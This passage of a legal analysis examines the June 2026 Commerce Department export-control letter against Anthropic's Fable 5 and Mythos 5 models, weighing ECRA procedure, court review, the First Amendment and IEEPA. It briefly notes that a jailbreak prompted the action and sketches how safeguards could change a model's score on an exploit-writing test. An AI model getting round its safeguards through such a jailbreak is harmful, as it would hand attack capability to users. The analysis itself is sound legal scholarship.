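These considerations would have mattered in June. On the first, Anthropic could have cited the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which found the same flaws as Fable in its tests. On the second, it could have cited the foreign employees who lost access to a model they might have helped repair. On the third, the government could have answered that a hosted model is easier to contain than a chip or a file, because the provider can close an account at any time.

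Once the agencies have identified a technology, § 4817(b)(1) requires Commerce to control its export, either through regulations or through "interim controls". Congress gave "informing a person that a license is required for export" as an example of an interim control, so an is-informed letter is a lawful way to act under § 4817. The disagreement is about whether Commerce may send one before the agencies have finished the identification process.

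The government's best argument rests on the word "interim". A temporary control is most useful while officials are still studying a danger, and waiting for public comments would defeat its purpose in an emergency. The government could also argue that Congress required a comment period for the process as a whole but did not say that each technology needs its own. Commerce asked for comments on emerging technologies, including AI, in 2018.

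The argument against is that § 4817(b)(1) covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". On this reading, identification comes first, and "interim" still has a meaning because the control covers the time between identification and a published rule, which can easily be a year or more. Asking the public about AI as a field is also very different from identifying two products as essential to national security. The law firm Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), written a month after the statute passed, interpreted it as "effectively" requiring an interagency, "regular order" process.

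The second reading fits the words better. It would still let the agencies act quickly in an emergency, since Congress did not say how long they must deliberate or exactly when the comment period must occur. Officials from the named departments could meet in the morning, identify a technology based on classified evidence, send a letter in the afternoon and open a comment period the following week. A court might well accept that as an interim control. Commerce doesn't appear to have done even this much in June.

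Congress could check whether Commerce identified Fable and Mythos under § 4817. The section requires Commerce to report to several committees at least every 180 days on its actions under the section, including identifications. A report covering June 12 is due by December 9, 2026. The Secretary of State must also propose international controls on any identified technology. If Commerce identified Fable and Mythos, both the report and the proposal should mention them.

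### A section with little history

Commerce has been slow to use § 4817. A congressional commission complained that Commerce had asked for comments twice, once on emerging and once on foundational technologies, but still had not produced the lists Congress wanted, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place*. Cremean also found that the government had been slow to add AI to the control list, even though it had flagged AI as a high-risk emerging technology.

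When BIS did use § 4817, it mostly adopted controls that other countries had agreed to. In August 2022, for example, it published a rule on four technologies that the Wassenaar countries had chosen the year before, including two materials for high-power chips and software for designing an advanced type of transistor. That rule gives the government some help with the separate question of whether "technology" in § 4817 covers software, since BIS evidently thought in 2022 that it did.

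The 2022 rule is also very different from the June letter, because BIS described each item technically, published the description and acted after years of international discussion. A Reuters report carried by Dawn described the letter's legal grounds under the heading "Powers used for the first time to stop Anthropic". The heading seems right if it refers to a private letter based on § 4817, since no earlier one is publicly known.

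### The House letter and Kessler's answer

In their June 18 letter to Lutnick, the four members of the U.S. House of Representatives asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process before treating the models as an emerging technology and, if not, on what basis it claimed the authority to skip it. They also asked whether Commerce would use that process if it intended to apply the control to other developers.

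The members cited § 4817(b)(2)(B) for the process, which is actually in subsection (a). The paragraph they cited only requires Commerce to consider restricted countries and likely users when it sets the level of a control. Because of this error, Commerce could easily answer the question as written without addressing the harder one.

Kessler, the head of BIS, came closest to replying at a hearing on July 14. According to S&P Global, he said that the Anthropic letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. When BIS issues such letters, he said, "we don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" as for a license. He said that another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had assessed the models.

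Kessler was right to distinguish a letter from a license, because the formal review by State, Defense and Energy applies to license applications. Oddly, several departments could have reviewed an application from Anthropic to serve one Canadian shop owner, but a ban on serving all foreigners required action only by Commerce.

His answer is also plausible for a letter that rests on § 744.22(b) alone. Section 4813(a) requires Commerce to act "in consultation with" the other three departments. But paragraph (15) requires Commerce to establish processes for sending notices, so the government could argue that the consultation took place when it wrote the regulation. A duty to consult also does not require the other departments' approval.

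Kessler's answer does not work for § 4817, which requires interagency coordination to identify a technology, whatever form the control later takes. If there was no interagency review, Commerce either relied on an earlier identification that has not been made public or had no "identified" technology to control. In the second case, § 744.22(b) would have to be the legal basis for the whole letter.

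No written answer from Commerce to the House members appears to be public. On August 3, five Democratic U.S. senators (2026) wrote to Lutnick and other officials and asked for an unclassified response within 30 days. They asked which legal authorities the administration would use and what opportunity a company would have to present technical evidence, ask for reconsideration or appeal. They also asked about model changes that officials request informally while an export control is a possible consequence, and how the government records those requests. No reply to this letter appears to be public either.

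At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies. ECRA gives his complaint some support, because § 4813(a)(12) requires Commerce to keep the public "appropriately apprised" of changes in policy. If Commerce decided in June that access to a model is an export, it changed a position that companies had relied on since 2009, and those companies learned of the change from the press.

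Private letters have advantages. Attackers might have learned that a working jailbreak existed from a published rule explaining why Fable was suddenly dangerous. Letters are also easy to withdraw. Commerce lifted the Anthropic requirement after 18 days. By contrast, it announced in May 2025 that it would repeal the entry for model weights but did not remove it until November 2026.

### Whether a public 0Y521 entry would be better

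Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical criteria for dangerous models in the 0Y521 category. BIS used the category for AI in January 2020, when it created a temporary entry, 0D521, for software that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite images. The entry named no company. It listed what the software had to do, including how it prepared sample images for training, so any developer could check its own product against the list. Cremean describes the existing controls on AI software as narrow and aimed at niche products, and 0D521 fits that description.

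Such an entry would fix several defects in the June letter. It would apply to every developer with a similar model, and the Defense and State Departments would have to agree to it. BIS would have to say whether a model is software or technology. Canadians would need no license, and the control would expire unless BIS renewed it. BIS also has its advisory committees review draft 0Y521 rules, so people from industry would see the criteria before they took effect.

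The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would not have to write general criteria, however. *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, where these entries appear, lets BIS describe an item "by model number" or more broadly. BIS could publish an entry for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and other developers would still have to guess at the criteria, as they did after the letter.

Good criteria would also be hard to write. Suppose BIS listed any model that can produce working attacks for at least 30 of 100 software flaws in a test, and that Mythos scored 60 while Fable, which has stronger safeguards, scored 2. If BIS tested models with their safeguards on, Fable would be unlisted until someone found a jailbreak that raised its score to 30 or more, and then a model already in public use would become controlled. If BIS tested the underlying model, Fable would be controlled however good its safeguards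 were. The measurement process in the June 2 executive order is classified, so BIS would need a different test if it wanted developers to determine for themselves whether their models are controlled.

Companies would still have no appeal within Commerce, because BIS excluded 0Y521 decisions from its normal appeals process. They can ask BIS to amend a regulation, but Arent Fox wondered in *BIS Publishes Final Regulation Creating 0Y521 ECCNs* whether BIS had ever granted such a request.

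A control list entry would leave the largest defect in place, because it determines which items need a license and doesn't change what counts as an export. Under the reasoning of BIS's 2014 opinion on hosted software, a 0Y521 entry for models would stop Anthropic from sending a copy of Mythos to a data center in Singapore without a license, but it would not stop a user in Singapore from sending prompts to California. To fix this, BIS would have to change its position on remote access openly, or Congress would have to change it by statute.

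To control copies of a model, BIS could send a private letter on the day it learned of a danger and publish a control list entry with technical criteria some weeks later. It did roughly this with Nvidia's chips in 2022.

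## What courts and the First Amendment allow

A company that thinks a federal agency has misread the law normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a judge set aside a decision that was arbitrary, skipped required public comment or exceeded the agency's statutory authority. Congress ruled out most such suits over export controls. A provision of ECRA, 50 U.S.C. § 4821, exempts Commerce's functions under that law from the APA's rulemaking requirements and its chapter on judicial review. A judge could therefore think the June 12 letter was badly reasoned, and even wrong about what an export is, and still have no power to strike it down.

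### The claims that survive

The leading decision on what court review remains is *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), from the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In 2017 BIS accused FedEx of 53 violations for carrying aircraft parts and other equipment to restricted recipients in France and Pakistan. FedEx settled for $500,000, then sued, arguing that Commerce could not hold a carrier strictly liable for aiding someone else's violation. The court held that FedEx had no APA claim but could still argue that Commerce had acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers.

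Such a claim rarely succeeds. The court called it "essentially a Hail Mary pass" and ruled against FedEx. The challenger has to show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition in the statute that is "clear and mandatory". Ordinary mistakes of law or fact aren't enough. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022, on Justia), the same court ruled against a Xinjiang textile company that Commerce had put on its list of restricted foreign parties because of human rights abuses. It found no clear prohibition on listing companies for that reason.

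Under this test, the strongest legal argument against the Anthropic letter may not be the one most likely to succeed in court. BIS's own opinions support the view that using a hosted model isn't an export, but ECRA doesn't expressly forbid Commerce to treat it as one. The argument that Commerce skipped the § 4817 process is somewhat better, because Congress limited that power to technologies the agencies have "identified". The government would answer that § 744.22(b) was enough on its own. The emergency-powers statute's rule on "informational materials" is closer to the kind of prohibition the court requires.

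One part of the FedEx opinion helps challengers. The court accepted that, even in an ultra vires case, the government can defend an action only with the reasons the agency gave when it acted. Lutnick cited military intelligence and emerging technology, so government lawyers would have trouble later defending his letter as a control on support by U.S. persons.

The strictness of the test is disputed, but the Supreme Court used the strict version in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*, a 2025 case about nuclear waste, and repeated the Hail Mary comparison. *The Right Standard for Ultra Vires Claims* (Shah 2026) discusses the question as it arose in *Trump v. Cook*, a Supreme Court case in which Shah and her colleagues filed a brief.

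ECRA doesn't bar constitutional claims. A due process claim looks weak, since the trial judge in the FedEx case asked only whether strict liability had a rational basis, and FedEx didn't appeal that ruling. Anthropic could have claimed that the order punished it for protected speech, because it had taken a public stand in its dispute with the Pentagon. The digital-rights group EFF notes that other models with similar hacking abilities faced no export controls. The government would point to the jailbreak and to how quickly it lifted the order. Separate litigation over the Pentagon's supply-chain label, which rests on other law, has produced mixed rulings. A district judge ruled for Anthropic (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026), but a divided appeals panel accepted the Pentagon's security reasons (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's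 Security Risk Suit Against DOD*).

A company could also disobey the letter and make its argument as a defendant. ECRA keeps the APA's hearing procedures for civil penalties. In a criminal case, prosecutors would have to prove a willful violation, and the judge would decide what "export" means without deferring to Commerce. The argument about hosted access would probably have its best chance in a criminal case, but few executives would risk a 20-year prison sentence to make it.

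However the challenge is brought, the challenger may not see all the evidence. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Judicial review of agency action*, the government may show classified information to the judge alone. That information could include technical findings that Lutnick left out of his letter.

### Deference after *Loper Bright*

For 40 years courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a practice called Chevron deference. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. The decision may not help a company challenging a new reading of "export", because it rested on the APA's judicial review chapter, from which ECRA is exempt. FedEx had asked the D.C. Circuit to apply something like the Chevron standard, and the court refused because that standard would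 have been too easy for FedEx to meet.

*Loper Bright* therefore matters mainly where a court interprets the statute in the ordinary way, as in a prosecution. Donohue (2026) finds that a growing number of national-security measures are subject to the APA and expects the trend to continue, but it would not help exporters much unless Congress amended § 4821. Moloney (2025) worries that the general retreat from agency power could weaken BIS, which depends on broad terms such as "national security", even though courts now review its decisions very little.

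Courts have also long been reluctant to second-guess the executive on foreign policy and national security, and *Loper Bright* didn't abolish that deference. The D.C. Circuit said it would have given Commerce "substantial deference" on those grounds alone. Such deference makes more sense for predictions, such as how likely Chinese military intelligence is to get hold of Mythos, than for whether a chat is an export, which doesn't depend on intelligence reports.

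The major questions doctrine could help a challenger more. Under it, courts expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency to use a power of great economic and political importance. Rasser describes the doctrine as central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision striking down the administration's emergency tariffs, although three of the six justices in the majority reached that result without it. A power to shut down a model with hundreds of millions of users looks like a major question, particularly because BIS had told companies since 2009 that hosted services weren't exports.

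The government could reply that it restricted two products from one company for 18 days, and that the major questions doctrine is a poor fit for an order about military intelligence. The tariff case weakens the second argument, because tariffs also involve foreign affairs. The ultra vires test is a bigger obstacle for a challenger. In the Xinjiang case, the court said that rules of interpretation can settle close cases but did not reveal the clear and mandatory prohibition that the test requires. A judge could say the same about the major questions doctrine.

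### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

The only known lawsuit against the order came from an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds drafting and case-management software for lawyers on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians who work in Canada (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). Legion sued in the federal trial court in Washington on June 23, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

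MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion asked the court to vacate the order and sought a preliminary injunction. Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and alleged violations of ECRA, the APA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). It also invoked the major questions doctrine and argued that Fable and its answers are informational materials.

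Section 4821 may block the APA claim because it exempts "functions" under ECRA from the APA. Legion could argue that an order outside ECRA isn't such a function. FedEx made this argument in a footnote, and the D.C. Circuit said it merely repackaged the ultra vires claim. The court also held that FedEx had raised the point too briefly, so Legion could try again with a fuller argument.

Legion probably had standing, which requires a concrete injury that the order caused and a court could remedy. The letter covered the Canadian developers directly. The government might argue that Anthropic, not Commerce, decided to cut off American customers, but courts also accept injuries that come from a third party's predictable reaction to a government order. Anthropic would have been the more natural plaintiff, but it was negotiating.

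Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. The government normally has 60 days to answer a complaint, so its answer wasn't due until late August. No news outlet appears to have reported an answer, a ruling or a dismissal by early December 2026.

Restored access removed the reason for a preliminary injunction, but it didn't necessarily make the whole case moot. A defendant that stops the challenged conduct after a lawsuit begins has to show that it can't reasonably be expected to resume it. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off the No Fly List and promised not to put him back based on the information it had at the time. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this wasn't enough. Lutnick promised less, since he expressly kept the right to reimpose the requirement.

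The government's best argument is that it lifted the order because of new safeguards and Anthropic's commitments, not to avoid a court ruling, and that a second order would rest on different facts. It could also argue that Legion has no particular reason to expect a second order. Legion has the stronger argument under *Fikre*, but a judge reluctant to decide a novel question about AI and national security could easily find the case moot. If the court does rule on Legion's claim, Legion will still have to meet the legal test that FedEx failed to meet.

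### The encryption cases

The First Amendment argument goes back to the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software as a munition. At the end of 1996, the government moved most encryption export controls from the State Department to the Commerce Department, while three lawsuits over the controls were under way.

The State Department told Philip Karn, an engineer, that he could export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which printed encryption source code, but that he needed a license to export a disk containing the same code. Karn sued, and a federal judge in Washington ruled against him in 1996. The judge assumed that the code was speech but found that the government was restricting the disk because it made encryption easy to use, not because of any idea the code expressed. The appeals court sent the case back after the Commerce Department took over encryption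 export controls, and the case ended without another First Amendment ruling once Commerce relaxed the rules in 2000.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle as a paper and as source code. A trial judge in California held that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed, two to one. It found that officials had almost unlimited discretion, that the rules set no firm deadline for a final decision, and that applicants couldn't get prompt review in court. The panel limited its ruling to source code and didn't decide whether object code was protected.

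The Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion later that year so that more judges could rehear the case, but the rehearing never happened because the government changed the rules. The trial court dismissed the rest of the case in 2003, after the government said it had no plans to enforce the rules against Bernstein's work. The panel's opinion, the most famous victory for the view that code is speech, is therefore not binding precedent, though courts may still find its reasoning persuasive.

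Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing code but would need a license for the electronic version. The trial judge upheld the rules, reasoning that source code is mainly functional rather than expressive. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it said that the code's function still matters and that courts should apply intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, the government needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and it can't restrict much more speech than the interest requires. The court sent the case back to be considered under new export rules, and there appears to have been no later ruling on the merits.

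EFF, which backed Bernstein's suit, says the suit helped establish that "code is speech". Hoefer writes that the debates after these suits settled that the government can control intangible code. These statements are compatible because, after *Junger*, source code is speech, but the government may still regulate it for its function if it can justify the burden on speech.

### Weights, answers and the hosted service

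**Published weights** are the closest parallel to the encryption cases. A laboratory that posts its weights lets other researchers study, test and modify the model, as Bernstein wanted others to do with Snuffle. But the Sixth Circuit protected source code because programmers read it, and nobody learns an idea by reading billions of weights. Researchers do learn from weights by analyzing them with other software, which makes the weights something like a scientific dataset.

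The government's best reply is that anyone who downloads the weights has a working tool, and that it would be restricting the tool, just as it would restrict a machine with a poem engraved on it. The Second Circuit accepted a similar argument in 2001, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, when it upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs. A court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to a control on published weights and ask how much the control improved security. It might improve security very little if an equally capable Chinese model was free to download. A licensing system would also have the defects that the *Bernstein* panel found, because ECRA gives a disappointed applicant almost no review in court. Closed weights raise much weaker speech concerns, because their owner is trying to keep them secret.

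**A model's answers** look the most like speech, because they are usually text that people read, though it is less clear whose speech they are. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a Florida trial judge was not prepared, at an early stage of the case, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech, but let the company assert its users' right to receive it. American readers have that right even if the author has no First Amendment rights.

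The government can restrict some of a model's answers even if they are speech. In *United States v. Chi Mak* (2012), the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of an engineer who tried to send naval technical data to China. The court treated the arms rules as regulating the data's military use rather than any viewpoint. The unpublished lathe design in Case C would probably get no more protection than a drawing. A rule covering every discussion of software flaws would be much harder to defend, because most of those discussions help people fix the flaws.

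**The hosted service** both produces expression and takes actions. A model can explain an attack, but it can also write the code, run it and try again when it fails. The government's argument about function is strongest here. The government could also cite *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that could have shut down a platform with 170 million American users. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny and accepted that national security could justify singling out one company.

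Congress passed the TikTok law after years of study, though, and allowed a sale as an alternative to a ban, whereas Lutnick acted by letter in a day. His order stopped translation and web design as well as hacking, which is hard to justify under a test that bars the government from restricting much more speech than necessary. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* quotes critics who called the controls "a prior restraint on expression justified by speculative risk". That description fits the controls better when they are applied to a foreign student in Boston, who has First Amendment rights, than to a user in Canada, who generally doesn't. But an American company can assert its own right to speak to users abroad if the model's answers are the company's speech.

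### What counts as published

A court can avoid the constitutional question if the regulations already exclude the item. The EAR exclude "published" technology and software, which the public can get and pass on freely. Under § 734.7, technology and software can be published through libraries, open conferences, public websites or subscriptions that anyone may buy.

Open weights on a public website fit this description. A license that forbids certain uses but lets people share the file probably doesn't change that. If the developer sends the weights only to approved researchers who aren't allowed to share them, the weights aren't published. BIS has made exceptions to § 734.7 for some encryption software and for files that let a 3D printer make gun parts, so it could make one for model weights. Such an exception would raise the First Amendment issues from *Bernstein* and *Junger* again.

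Whether the exclusion covers an answer depends on the answer's content. If a model repeats a method from a journal, the method is published and the provider needs no license to send it, however dangerous it is. Answers that combine public facts into something new are harder to classify. Suppose two journals describe separate ways to make a lathe more precise, and the model works out how to use both on one machine. If the combination is what takes the lathe to 0.9 micrometers, the government could argue that the way to combine the two public methods is itself unpublished "required" technology. The provider would answer that any competent engineer could have combined the articles. The text of § 734.7 doesn't settle the point, and the provider seldom knows which sources an answer came from.

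The exclusion seems a weak defense for Fable, despite Harvard Law Review's suggestion. Anyone could use the model to get answers, but subscribers couldn't get its weights or pass it on. The defense fails altogether for Mythos, which only selected partners could use.

Public access to the model creates a problem for the whole-model theory. If subscribers receive the model by using it, Anthropic had been giving it to any member of the public who signed up. If they don't receive it, there was no export. The government can avoid this problem by saying that subscribers received the model but couldn't redistribute it, though it would then have to explain how someone can receive software and have nothing to redistribute.

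### Emergency powers as an alternative

IEEPA lets the President regulate many transactions with foreigners after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. It covers services, including the cloud services in Treasury's Russia sanctions, so the government wouldn't have to prove that a chat is an export. An existing emergency order on information technology, Executive Order 13873, is a possible basis, but according to Harvard Law Review it fits poorly because it concerns imports and requires officials to identify foreign adversaries. The President could declare a new emergency, but it would still be odd to target Canada.

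Under IEEPA, the government would also lose some of its protection in court. ECRA exempts Commerce from APA review, but IEEPA has no such exemption, so the APA applies, as the D.C. Circuit (2010) explained when the EAR temporarily rested on IEEPA. A company could then argue ordinary legal error, and under *Loper Bright* the court would use its own judgment about what the statute means.

The main obstacle to using IEEPA is the Berman Amendment, which bars the President from using the statute to restrict exports of "informational materials" in any format. In 2020, the first Trump administration tried to ban TikTok under IEEPA. The Commerce Department argued that it was regulating business services, not videos. Judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked the restrictions, partly because they would have stopped people from sharing informational materials.

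An AI company would compare its service to TikTok. The government would reply that TikTok carries videos its users have already made, while a model writes its answers in response to requests. Treasury has long taken the position that the Berman Amendment doesn't protect material that doesn't exist when the parties make their deal. In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), the Third Circuit upheld the conviction of a chemical engineer who had supplied Iranian customers with planning software and tailored advice. A customized design for a foreign factory looks like what he supplied, but a newly generated essay on Roman history doesn't.

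Harvard Law Review describes IEEPA's Berman Amendment as a limit that the EAR lack. That appears to be mistaken, because § 4813(b) of ECRA bars Commerce from using the statute to restrict items that the amendment protects. If the limit does apply, Legion's argument about informational materials matters even though Lutnick relied on ECRA, and it gives Legion a specific statutory prohibition that FedEx didn't have.

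Legion would still have to show that Fable or its answers clearly qualify. The amendment also has an exception for some material that the government controls for national security under an older export statute. Congress has since repealed most of that statute, and it is unclear how the exception applies to a control that Commerce created by letter under ECRA.

### Which theory is most exposed

The weights theory is the safest in court when someone sends closed weights abroad. BIS published a rule that treated weights as an item, a file crosses the border, and closed weights communicate very little. The theory is weaker for the foreign engineer in California, because opening the file may not "reveal" anything. It is weakest if BIS tries to control weights that a developer wants to publish.

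The support theory rests on ECRA, which names foreign military and intelligence services, and on § 744.6, which expressly covers services. The Supreme Court upheld a comparable ban in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), holding that Congress could forbid Americans from training designated terrorist groups even in peaceful advocacy when they knew who was receiving the training. An AI company that knowingly serves the GRU would have little chance of successfully challenging the rule. The theory is defensible because it requires knowledge and a connection to a "specific" end user, and applying it to unknown users would remove both.

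The output theory has good support in the text of the regulations, but applying it would restrict information directly. A penalty for sending a user in China an unpublished machine-tool design would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. The provider would have better arguments if the answer drew on public sources or discussed hacking in general terms. A court might also be reluctant to punish a company for one sentence, among the billions its model generated, that nobody at the company had read.

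The whole-model theory is the most vulnerable in court. The definition of release, BIS's past opinions, the major questions doctrine and the First Amendment all count against it. It could still survive in practice, because a company that sues under ECRA has to prove a flagrant violation, and Commerce can withdraw a letter before a judge rules.
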